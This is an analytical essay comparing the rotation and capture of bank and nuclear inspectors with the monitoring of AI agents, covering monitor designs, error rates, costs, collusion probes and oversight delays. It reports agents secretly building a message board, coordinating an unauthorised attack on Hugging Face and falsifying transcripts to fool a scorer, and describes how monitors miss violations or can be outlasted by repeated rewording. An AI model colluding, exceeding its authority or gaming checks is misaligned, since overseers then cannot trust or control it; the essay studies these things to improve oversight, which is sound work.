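Otting's predecessor, Keith Noreika, had already paused the plan as acting head of the OCC. He rejected the idea that working on site makes examiners sympathetic to banks. He said that when he was a lawyer for banks, the OCC's rooms were "entirely sacred space" and bankers weren't allowed to eat lunch with the examiners.

Property and travel costs are real, and Noreika's experience is some evidence that a regulator can keep its distance inside a bank. But a ban on shared lunches doesn't help an examiner compare one bank with another. Rotating examiners between banks would help, but the OCC's reviewers had found a year earlier that its new rotation policy mostly didn't do this, because it let examiners change assignments within the same bank team. The policy also excluded staff represented by a union.

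The New York Fed had a similar plan for most of its roughly 200 resident examiners. By late 2017 only a few had moved.

### How long an overseer may stay

The OCC's rotation rules still had a large gap when GAO reviewed them in 2019. An examiner-in-charge had to move to another bank every five years. A team lead had to change posts every ten, but the new post could be at the same bank. Somebody could lead the credit risk team for ten years and then the asset management team for another ten, spending twenty years with the same bank.

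GAO was also concerned that examination teams had to delete drafts of key documents and didn't have to record the internal discussions, or the conversations with a bank, that led to important decisions. If an examiner drafted a harsh finding and her superior softened it after a call from the bank, there might be no record of either the draft or the call. This makes capture hard to detect, even for a regulator that wants to find it.

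The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) assessed its own risk of capture using only the tone of its press coverage and the extent to which its examiners rotated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made nine recommendations, of which the OCC agreed with one, disagreed with five and took no position on three. GAO based its findings on the OCC's policies, interviews with 69 employees and the files of three examinations. It was looking for weak safeguards and did not estimate how often examiners actually favour banks.

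A later GAO review, of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in November 2024, suggests that an overseer can grow too close to a bank without working inside it. The FDIC, which insures deposits and supervises banks, rotated the examiners who led its examinations of large banks, but not the case managers, who have authority over important decisions and aren't always on site. Several examiners told GAO that managers had overridden their assessments without consulting them or giving adequate support. In 2026 GAO again urged the FDIC to consider rotating case managers, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

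The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear sites in the United States, also places inspectors permanently on site. Hanson (2025), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*, called them "the eyes and ears of the agency". The NRC (2013) set out a seven-year limit on a resident inspector's tour, which the commission raised to ten years in September 2025. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, attributed the increase to continued difficulty in filling the posts, not to any finding that inspectors stay objective for longer than the commission had thought.

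The ten-year limit now appears in the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026), a manual for inspectors at certain nuclear fuel facilities, which took effect on 29 June 2026. The limit is stricter in one respect than the OCC's rule for team leads, because a promotion at the same site doesn't restart the ten years. Under the manual, inspectors shouldn't normally return to a site even after working elsewhere.

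The manual also has two provisions that bank regulators could borrow. Each inspector must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site, so that she can compare it with her own. Resident inspectors should also spend at least 50 hours a year at each site at night, at weekends or on holidays, and avoid a predictable pattern. These hours work somewhat like a random audit, because staff who knew when the inspector would be away could otherwise take shortcuts then.

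The NRC seems to have trouble keeping to its own standards. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reported an investigation into inconsistent guidance on resident inspectors' assignments and objectivity. The NRC (2026) then rated 17 measures of its reactor oversight for the previous year. Three were red, including the one for inspectors' objectivity through diverse experience. Neither result establishes that inspectors were biased.

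Rotation also has a drawback, because the departing inspector takes much of her knowledge of the site with her and the newcomer has to learn how it works. The NRC aims for about three months of overlap between the two, though it admits that a sudden departure can make this impossible. The OCC's foreign reviewers advised staggering the rotations so that some of the team always knows the bank.

### What closeness adds to public data

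The US Federal Reserve spent $1.84 billion on bank supervision in 2019 and the OCC spent $965 million in its 2019 financial year, while the FDIC budgeted $1.06 billion for 2020. These figures cover all supervision, so they don't show the extra cost of putting examiners inside banks. They come from *Bank Supervision as Information Production* by Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), who had access to the Federal Reserve's confidential ratings of 2,593 bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks.

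The ratings run from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). The researchers built a model that predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its financial reports and, if its shares were traded, market data. They then subtracted the prediction, rounded to a whole number, from the examiner's rating. If the model predicted a 2 and the examiner gave a 3, the difference was +1, meaning the examiner was tougher than expected.

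The model explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings, but it used the previous rating, which was confidential and already contained what earlier examiners had learnt. The result therefore doesn't show that an outsider could do nearly as well as an examiner.

If examiners learn something by being on site, their ratings should differ more from the prediction when they work there. The average difference, ignoring its direction, was slightly larger for on-site examinations than for off-site ones, by 0.027 grades. Since both ratings are whole numbers, that is roughly 27 extra one-grade disagreements in every 1,000 examinations. The effect came mostly from privately held companies, with little difference at publicly traded ones. Examiners based 50 miles or more from a bank gave ratings 0.033 grades closer to the prediction.

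The study gives a reason to doubt that resident teams are worth their cost at the largest banks. It suggests that being on site adds the least at publicly traded banks, which include those where regulators are on site the most, such as JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup, where the OCC stations its teams. But the study doesn't settle the question, because it covers on-site examinations in general, not resident teams, and the largest companies left the rating system it uses in 2019. Resident examiners may also find specific problems that a bank fixes before they affect its rating.

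A larger difference from the prediction isn't always a sign of better information, either. Part of the difference depends on the examiner rather than on what she found, because some examiners were consistently tougher than others. If an examiner's ratings of other banks averaged one grade tougher than predicted, her rating of the next bank tended to be a quarter of a grade tougher than predicted.

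Leniency also seems to do harm. When examiners were more lenient than predicted, bad loans later rose by 0.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. Companies rated one grade tougher than predicted later shrank their assets by 5.9%. However, Beyhaghi and colleagues did not show that closeness causes leniency, because their tests of distance and on-site work measured only the size of the disagreement. Experiments with inspectors who return to the same site provide more direct evidence on that question.

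Rotating examiners wouldn't cure every kind of leniency in the study. Examiners as a group were most lenient during the 2008 financial crisis, toughest in 2014, and more lenient again before the bank failures of 2023. If all examiners become more lenient at the same time, replacing one with another won't make a bank's supervision stricter.

### Overseers inside AI companies

AI companies are beginning to adopt similar arrangements. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would also put evaluators inside the laboratories. These evaluators would probably depend on the developers to explain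 new systems, much as the New York Fed's officials depended on Beim to explain swaps.

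## Monitor models assigned to individual AI agents

Bank examiners often need explanations from bankers to understand what they are looking at. A monitor model depends less on such explanations because the company running an AI agent can give the monitor a record of what the agent did.

### From payment order to verdict

Suppose a worker agent in the payments office is about to send a supplier $9,000. The software that runs the agent holds the order back and passes a record to the monitor. The record can include:

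- the agent's actions, or *tool calls*, which are commands to other software, such as the payment order
- messages, such as the team lead's instructions and the agent's replies
- the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting
- its *activations*, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it reads and writes

The monitor returns a verdict, a score, an explanation or a combination. A score might be a 30% chance of a violation, and the company sets the threshold at which the software blocks a payment. A lower threshold means fewer missed violations but more false alarms. An explanation takes longer to produce, but the agent can use it to fix the order.

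The software then lets the payment through, blocks it, sends it back for correction or asks a human. Asking a human is a weaker safeguard when requests are frequent, because people stop reading them. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. They are more careful with bigger decisions, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. It also reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

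Auto mode replaces the human who approves each action with a monitor model. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the tool results. Anthropic left these out because an agent might persuade the monitor to make a bad decision, and because a web page or file might contain planted instructions. When its engineers included the agent's messages and the tool results, the monitor did worse on a set of real violations. When they showed the monitor only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

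In the payments office, a monitor without the tool results would receive the team lead's request to pay an invoice, but not the invoice itself. It therefore couldn't check whether the worker had copied the amount or made it up.

According to the trade news site IT Brief UK, OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents normally sees the whole conversation, including chains of thought and tool results, and passes only suspicious cases to humans. One such case led OpenAI to rewrite a prompt whose wording had encouraged the bad behaviour. The new prompt made similar incidents rarer but didn't end them. Reading an agent's reasoning can reveal a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action. A monitor that ignores the reasoning can still catch a harmful action when the reasoning looks innocent, so Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary.

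### Fixed rules, classifiers and language models

A monitor can be a fixed rule, a small classifier or a full language model. A fixed rule is ordinary code that can, for example, add up the day's payments to a supplier and block any that would take the total above $10,000. It is fast and predictable, but it only works for violations that somebody can define exactly, so it can't tell whether an invoice is genuine.

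A classifier is a model that learns from examples of permitted and forbidden conduct and returns a score. It can recognise violations that are hard to define, as long as they resemble its examples. A full language model can read a written policy, take the circumstances into account and give reasons, but it is slower and more expensive than a classifier.

Auto mode combines fixed rules with a language model. The rules always allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo. Most other actions go to the language model, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of another agent. The model first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, it rereads the same record and reasons in writing before deciding.

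In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (saved lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete a batch of them. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the monitor blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the software instructs the agent to find a safer way. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

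The supervisors in *Enforcement Agents* followed a fixed rule in a much simpler environment. Six simulated drones guarded the centre of a map, and one of them, chosen at random, ignored intruders. If a supervisor detected a drone doing nothing near an intruder, it switched the drone back to normal behaviour. A run succeeded if the drones protected the centre for 1,200 time steps.

The reported success rate was 0% without supervisors, 7.4% with one and 26.7% with two, with 30 runs of each. But the study's log contains only one success with a single supervisor, a rate of 3.3% that could easily be due to chance. The log contains eight successes with two supervisors, which matches the reported rate.

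Two supervisors corrected the bad drone in 19 runs, but the drones still lost 11 of them. The supervisors may have acted too late, since they could only see nearby drones. Because every run included a bad drone, the study can't rule out that six well-behaved drones would also lose most of the time. The researchers acknowledge that a supervisor may struggle to distinguish a disobedient drone from a merely passive one.

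### Error rates in real use

Anthropic tested auto mode on its employees' use of Claude Code and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Quick check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real violations | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes most false alarms but also lets some violations through. In the payments office, with 1,287 permitted actions and 13 violations a day, the quick check alone would raise about 109 false alarms and miss about one violation. Both checks together would raise about five false alarms and miss about two violations. Most companies would probably accept the extra miss if each false alarm stops a payment, but they might not if each miss could empty an account.

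In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program) hasn't authorised the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic's engineers tried to fix this by rewording the monitor's instructions, but every fix they found had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits.

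The 17% miss rate is uncertain. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so violations that nobody noticed are missing from the sample. If those are harder for a monitor to detect, the real miss rate is higher.

A harder test produced much worse results. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an experiment with 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode stopped only 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, missing 81%. It also blocked 22 of 111 permitted actions. Some of the violations it missed never reached the language model because fixed rules had already allowed them. But even among the 160 actions that the language model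 was meant to judge, auto mode missed 70% of the violations.

These scenarios are not a sample of ordinary work, so the 81% doesn't refute Anthropic's 17%. But the gap means that a company can't assume a miss rate measured elsewhere applies to its own work.

The share of sessions with a refusal doesn't show how accurate a monitor is. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 permitted actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false alarm. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer's team found at least one refusal in roughly 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the monitor is useful, but false alarms alone could have produced that result.

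### The price of reading everything

The best figures on how much computing power monitors use come from Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These monitors stop users from getting dangerous information out of Claude, especially about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They check conversations rather than agents' actions, but their two-stage design can work for both.

The first version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers used one classifier for the user's request and another for Claude's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the extra computing by sampling 1,000 real exchanges and counting how much text each classifier would have to process. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the increase at 23.7%. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that got past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%.

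Checking the request and the reply separately can miss harmful content. A reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless unless the classifier also sees that the request used the phrase as code for chemicals. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that reads the request and reply together. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost about 50% more to run.

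To bring the cost down, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads every exchange, and the expensive one reads only those that the cheap one flags. The cost per exchange is then

*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap check, *c*₂ is the cost of the expensive one and *e* is the share of exchanges that the cheap check flags. The cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the expensive one and flagged about 10% of exchanges. So the two together cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the expensive classifier on everything. Because the cheap check runs on every exchange, it accounted for about 77% of that cost.

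Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the first check by replacing it with a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads Claude's activations. Claude computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no extra work. It sends suspicious exchanges to a second check, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

According to Anthropic, the finished system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.0. In a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues also report a fortyfold reduction in computation relative to the compute-intensive single classifier, not the first version.

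In a two-stage monitor, the second check, which uses more compute, never runs on violations that the first one misses. The first check therefore has to flag generously, which is acceptable because a flag at that stage leads only to a closer look, not a refusal.

It is unclear how cheap agent monitoring can become. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and a monitor may need to read many of them to understand the latest one. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by its Astra model for customers and acknowledges a "significant compute cost", though *Exstill* gives no figure.

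Giving each agent its own monitor shouldn't add much to the cost of monitoring, which depends mainly on how much text the monitors read. Thirteen dedicated monitors should cost about as much as a shared pool that reads the same thirteen agents' records. Dedicated monitors may even be cheaper, since a pooled monitor has to read an agent's history before it can judge the latest action.

Computing is only part of the cost. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, consider a bank whose agents check the identities and credit histories of new customers. They argue that storing every step of every agent's work would be impractically expensive, and that someone who knows banking still has to review the alerts.

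### What each monitor sees of a shared plan

A monitor can't find a pattern in records it doesn't have, however cheap and accurate it is. The three payments of $4,000 to one supplier were a small example. A much larger one occurred at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI used a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. The agents weren't supposed to communicate or reach the internet, but they could download software packages from a shared store. Some tasks were impossible, and an agent stuck on one asked for help by creating a folder in the store and writing its message in the folder's name.

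Other agents found the folder and replied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board within five days, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how OpenAI scored the test.

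A monitor assigned to one of these agents might have seen the agent create an oddly named folder in a store it had permission to use. The monitor couldn't have known from that record alone that hundreds of agents were dividing up work. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. The agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on to others. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

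To work this out, METR had to match messages to the agents that wrote and read them across about 1,300 very long transcripts. This used roughly $400,000 worth of AI analysis. The AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large part of the data, and the team took some time to notice.

Many of the agents' actions in the incident were plainly wrong on their own, such as using other people's passwords to get into Hugging Face, so it is not a clean example of harmless actions adding up to harm. Some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI later ran its action-reviewing model on some of the records and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. A monitor for each agent might therefore well have exposed the attack, even if no monitor understood the whole network.

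OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was already monitoring chains of thought in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations discussed there. The company had also left out other safeguards that it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

One of OpenAI's network security tools raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store as a message board, an earlier version of the one they used in July. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents' activity then overloaded the store, which failed on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the incident still didn't realise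 what the message board meant, and the agents built a new one the next day.

A network tool that watched no agent in particular had therefore alerted staff to the joint behaviour, but they let it continue, which a better monitor would not have fixed. OpenAI has since told staff to pause any activity that triggers an alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It also requires chain-of-thought monitoring in all training and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

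OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned, but OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learnt from the incident, and an attack is easier to recognise after studying it. METR couldn't check the claim because its investigation didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

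It is also unclear whether agents have altered the records that monitors rely on. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, apparently to test how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors ultimately receive. Both statements can be true only if the monitors receive different logs from the ones METR received. In either case, a monitor needs a record that the agent can't alter.

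### Watching the links between agents

Checking what agents pass to each other can reveal more of a shared plan, and the simplest messages to check are the orders one agent gives another. When a Claude Code agent delegates work to another agent, auto mode checks the assignment before it goes out. Anthropic says the check has to happen then because the second agent's monitor treats the assignment as if it came from the user. In the payments office, a worker's monitor might accept a $12,000 payment because the team lead ordered it. A check on the lead's order could test whether the company had consented.

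Auto mode also reviews the second agent's full history when that agent returns its work, in case something it read during the task misled it. If the monitor finds a problem, it attaches a warning to the results but doesn't withhold them.

These checks don't cover agents that communicate outside the lines of command. The payments office has twelve lines of command, but its thirteen agents could form 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of sender and receiver. For 1,200 agents, the number is more than 1.4 million. It would usually be easier to monitor the places that agents share, such as a package store or a bank account. A fixed rule on the company's account would catch the three $4,000 payments.

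In some systems, agents can also communicate by passing activations directly to one another, which saves time but leaves no text for a human or a language model to read. Kaur, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, built a monitor for this in a simulated auction where some bidders secretly tried to keep prices down. The monitor checks whether a handover looks unusual compared with honest ones, and whether it makes the receiver bid lower than it otherwise would. It then looks for internal features that are rare in honest handovers.

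The monitor's AUROC score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case of collusion above a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The monitor averaged 0.993 when both agents used the same kind of model and 0.854 when they used different kinds. Its score stayed at 0.917 or above with as many as 100 bidders.

In the largest auctions, the monitor had to check at most about 0.2% of the possible links. That figure includes only the handovers the experimenters had scheduled between colluding bidders, and a company wouldn't know in advance which links to watch. To learn how a message changed a bid, the monitor also needs a comparison run in which the agent receives a harmless message or none. Comparison runs are easy in a simulation but could be expensive in a working office.

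Someone must also have the access needed to monitor the link between agents. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which studies rules in a simulated town of AI agents, notes that a single party runs all the agents and the engine that applies the rules. But a buyer's agent and a seller's agent may belong to different companies, with no third party that both trust. The payments office could monitor its own workers, but it would need a supplier's permission to read the records of the supplier's agent.

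### Collusion detectors that read the instructions

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found that high scores on collusion tests can also be misleading. It re-examined probes for collusion, some of which had scored close to a perfect 1. In the original tests, the experimenters had instructed all of the colluding agents, and none of the honest ones, to collude. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the instruction, regardless of what the agent decided to do.

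Mohsin and Rahman simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. They also included agents that were told to collude but refused. One published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing. Their reconstruction of another detector flagged 88% of the colluders and 85% of the refusers. Their own best probe appeared to separate the two groups perfectly, but its score fell to 0.61 once they removed the instruction from the text the agents had read.

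Scoring monitors after the vote can also inflate the results. A simple rule that flags votes for the colluders' option scores 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it, when there is still time to intervene. Comparisons with monitors that read the discussion can also be unfair, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued publicly for the group's preferred option before the vote, which left little for such a monitor to detect.

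Kaur and colleagues' auction avoids part of the problem. They included runs in which bidders aimed to collude but never received the secret message, so they could separate the effect of the message from that of the aim. They had no bidders that received the message but refused to act on it.

Real agents may start colluding without anyone instructing them to. OpenAI never told its agents to build a message board, so a detector that looks for such an instruction might have found nothing in the first agent's record.

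Mohsin and Rahman found some evidence that activations reveal an agent's decision to collude, not just its instructions. They gave agents identical instructions, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on those choices. The probe still scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. At a threshold that raised a false alarm in 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of the attempts before the vote. In another test, they trained some agents to have the goal of colluding and gave them no instruction. The probes in that test scored 0.995, though they may have partly detected traces of the training.

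## How oversight slows decisions

A monitor that can stop a bad payment before it goes out also has to hold up the good ones. *Decision latency* is the time from when an agent is ready to act to when it may act. Oversight adds to it in four ways:

- the check itself takes time
- the overseer may be busy with another case
- the agent may dispute the verdict, and somebody then has to settle the matter
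- the overseer may raise a false alarm, and the agent then repeats work that was fine

The average delay per action is

*w* + *c* + *dD* + *fR*,

where *w* is the wait for the overseer and *c* is the length of the check. A share *d* of actions ends in a dispute that takes time *D* to settle, and a share *f* leads to repeated work that takes time *R*. A company that measures only *c* can badly underestimate the delay, because a rare dispute may last hundreds of times longer than a check.

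### Ten seconds of work and two of checking

Suppose a worker in the payments office takes 10 seconds to prepare a payment and then waits 2 seconds for its own overseer to check it. The worker completes 300 payments an hour instead of 360, so throughput falls by a sixth. The overseer works for 2 seconds in every 12, so it is idle five-sixths of the time.

If all thirteen agents work like this, their overseers together do about as much checking as 2.2 fully occupied ones could. Four shared overseers would be busy roughly half the time.

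The monitor model in *StepGuard* (2026) took 0.6 seconds per check. With about four checks per task, it accounted for 7% of the time agents spent on a standard set of test tasks. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), the agent took 3.75 seconds per step and the monitor added 1.57, enough to cut throughput by almost 30%.

Screening out the easy cases first greatly reduces the delay. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a language model took 1.2 seconds to judge an action, or 2.4 seconds for a typical run with two actions. Fast fixed checks left 3.1% of actions for the language model, which reduced the average delay to 0.07 seconds per run.

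### Waiting for a busy overseer

Queues form when agents carry on with other work while they wait for a check. No queue forms in the ten-second example, because the worker stops for every check and so can't submit a second payment before the first comes back.

Suppose ten workers submit payments at random moments, each to its own overseer, and every overseer is busy 80% of the time. The simplest standard model of such a queue, called M/M/1, gives an average wait of

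*s* × *u* / (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average length of a check and *u* is the share of time the overseer is busy. At 80%, that is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 check-times. A payment therefore waits 8 seconds on average for a check that takes 2.

Now suppose the same ten overseers take payments from a single queue. The average wait becomes

*s* × *C* / (*m*(1 − *u*)),

where *m* is the number of overseers and *C* is the chance that all of them are busy when a payment arrives. The Erlang C formula, which comes from the study of telephone exchanges, gives this chance as *C* = *B* / (*A* + *B*). Here *A* is the sum of *a*ᵏ/*k*! for *k* from 0 to *m* − 1, *B* is *a*ᵐ / (*m*!(1 − *u*)), and *a* = *mu*. For ten overseers at 80%, *C* is about 0.41, so the wait is 0.41 / (10 × 0.2), or about 0.2 check-times.

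| Share of time overseers are busy | Average wait, own overseer | Average wait, pool of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 check-time | 0.01 check-times |
| 80% | 4 check-times | 0.2 check-times |
| 90% | 9 check-times | 0.7 check-times |

The pool shortens waits because no payment waits while an overseer is free. Even with nine pooled overseers, the average wait would be about 0.65 times the length of an average check, still shorter than with ten dedicated ones.

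These formulas assume that payments arrive independently at a steady average rate and that check lengths vary widely. If every check took the same time, the wait for a dedicated overseer that is busy 80% of the time would halve to 2 check-times. If every supplier sends its invoices on the last day of the month, long queues will form in both designs.

The comparison also assumes that a pooled overseer works as fast as a dedicated one, which is doubtful because a pooled overseer knows each agent less well. If looking up a worker's usual suppliers makes each check 20% longer, the pool is busy 96% of the time. A payment then takes about 3.8 of the original check-times to get a verdict, including waiting, compared with 5 for a dedicated overseer. If checks take 25% longer, the pool has no spare time and the queue keeps growing, so at this load a fairly small loss of familiarity is enough to cancel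 the advantage of pooling.

Monitor models probably lose less time than human overseers do, because an operator can give any copy the same history. For example, the reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, receives a compact transcript with each request. An operator can also start more copies when the queue grows, if it has enough computers to run them. I expect long queues mainly where monitors pass cases to human reviewers.

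### False alarms on long tasks

A monitor with a false alarm rate of 1% per action will stop at least once in about 63% of tasks made up of 100 permitted actions. The chance that it clears all 100 actions is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would stop about a third of these tasks. Keeping that share below one in ten requires a rate of about 0.1% or lower.

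This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a monitor repeatedly flags the same unfamiliar supplier, its false alarms will be concentrated in fewer tasks, though the average will still be one per 100 actions.

The delay from a false alarm depends on how it is resolved. In the payments office, 100 actions take 1,000 seconds of work and 200 seconds of checking. If the worker can prepare the payment again and pass a second check, one false alarm adds 12 seconds. If a person has to release the payment and takes ten minutes to respond, the false alarm adds 600 seconds, three times the total checking time for all 100 actions.

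There is good reason to let agents recover without human help. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode of Codex in which a separate agent reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. In this mode, sessions stop for a human roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99% of the actions it sees, and Codex often finds a safer way to continue after a refusal.

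An agent that is allowed to retry after a rejection can keep rewording a request for a forbidden payment until its overseer misses the violation. If the overseer misses 17% of violations and the agent makes three independent attempts, the payment has a 43% chance of getting through. Limiting the number of attempts reduces this risk but slows some decisions.

Real disagreements between an agent and its overseer take longer to resolve because somebody has to hear both sides. Under dual command, they can end in deadlock. In an office, a superior can rule on them, but only after understanding the issue.

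A monitor's explanation can shorten human review. The monitor in *SAFETY SENTRY* gives reasons for its decisions and, when it refers a decision to a human, includes a question for that person. A simpler classifier took only 0.15 seconds per step but returned only "safe" or "unsafe", so a reviewer had to read the whole record to find the problem. The explanation adds about 1.4 seconds to each step. If it saves the reviewer two minutes per case, it saves time overall when more than about one step in 85 goes to a human.

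### When a decision passes through several levels

Suppose a payment of $12,000 needs approval from a worker, a team lead and the coordinator before it goes to the company for consent. Each has its own overseer, which must agree before the payment moves up. At each level the payment waits 8 seconds for the overseer and 2 seconds for the check. About 1 payment in 100 leads to a ten-minute dispute, which adds 6 seconds on average. Another 1 in 100 needs 20 seconds of repeated work, which adds an average of 0.2 seconds.

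Oversight delays a payment by an average of 16.2 seconds per level, or about 49 seconds across all three. The work itself takes 30 seconds if each agent needs ten seconds. Most payments wait only about 30 seconds for oversight, but suppliers will complain about the roughly 3% that run into at least one dispute and take more than ten minutes.

Hierarchies are slow even without overseers, because information takes time to move up. In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (1993), the economist Radner modelled managers as processors of limited capacity. He measured a hierarchy by how many managers it uses and how long it takes to carry out a decision after receiving information.

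Suppose the office needs to find the cheapest of 64 bids, and a manager takes one minute to read a bid and compare it with the best so far. One manager would take 64 minutes. Eight managers can read eight bids each in 8 minutes, which leaves eight candidates. Half of the managers then each pass their candidate to a colleague, who compares it with his own. This takes another minute and leaves four candidates. Two more one-minute rounds leave a single bid, for a total of 11 minutes.

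In general, *P* managers can process *N* items in

*N*/*P* + log₂ *P*

units of time, as Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out. (For simplicity, *P* is a power of 2 and divides *N*.) The first term falls as the company hires more managers, but the second rises. Sixteen managers need 8 minutes for the 64 bids, 32 need 7, and 64 also need 7. Beyond a certain point, extra managers save no time because somebody still has to combine their results.

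Radner's fastest hierarchy is unusual in that everyone reads bids, including the top manager, whose direct subordinates have different ranks. In a conventional hierarchy, senior managers sit idle until their subordinates report. A boss and eight subordinates take 16 minutes to do the same job if the subordinates do all the reading.

Radner's managers have no overseers, but it is easy to add them. Suppose an overseer must check each result before a manager passes it on, and must also check the final choice. If a check takes *c* units of time, the total becomes

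*N*/*P* + (1 + *c*) log₂ *P* + *c*.

One-minute checks raise the best possible time for the 64 bids from 7 minutes to 13. Checks also change the best size for the hierarchy. Without them, 32 managers are as fast as any larger number, but with three-minute checks, 8 or 16 managers are fastest, at 23 minutes. A company gains more from reducing handovers when checks are slower.

A faster hierarchy can also be more accurate. Schulte and Grüner modeled managers who make mistakes and found that Radner's hierarchy was more likely to pick the best option than two conventional hierarchies were. In Radner's hierarchy, the best option goes through fewer comparisons on its way to the top, so managers have fewer chances to reject it by mistake. Similarly, every level where an overseer can stop a legitimate payment adds another chance of a false alarm.

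An extra level can still make some decisions faster. In *Hierarchical computation of the resource allocation problem*, Van Zandt (1994) compared a central office that allocates resources directly to *n* shops with one that allocates them to divisions, which then allocate them to their shops. The extra level increases the centre's total delay from 4 + log₂ *n* to 8 + log₂ *n* periods, or from 10 to 14 periods for 64 shops in eight divisions. But each division needs only 7 periods to make its own allocation, so it uses newer information than the single central office could.

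Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, likewise found that delay doesn't always limit an organisation's size, because decisions can combine recent data on some matters with older data on others. Both models assume honest agents who only need time to calculate, so they leave out the reason for having overseers. They do suggest that a local decision is delayed less than one that has to go to the top and back.

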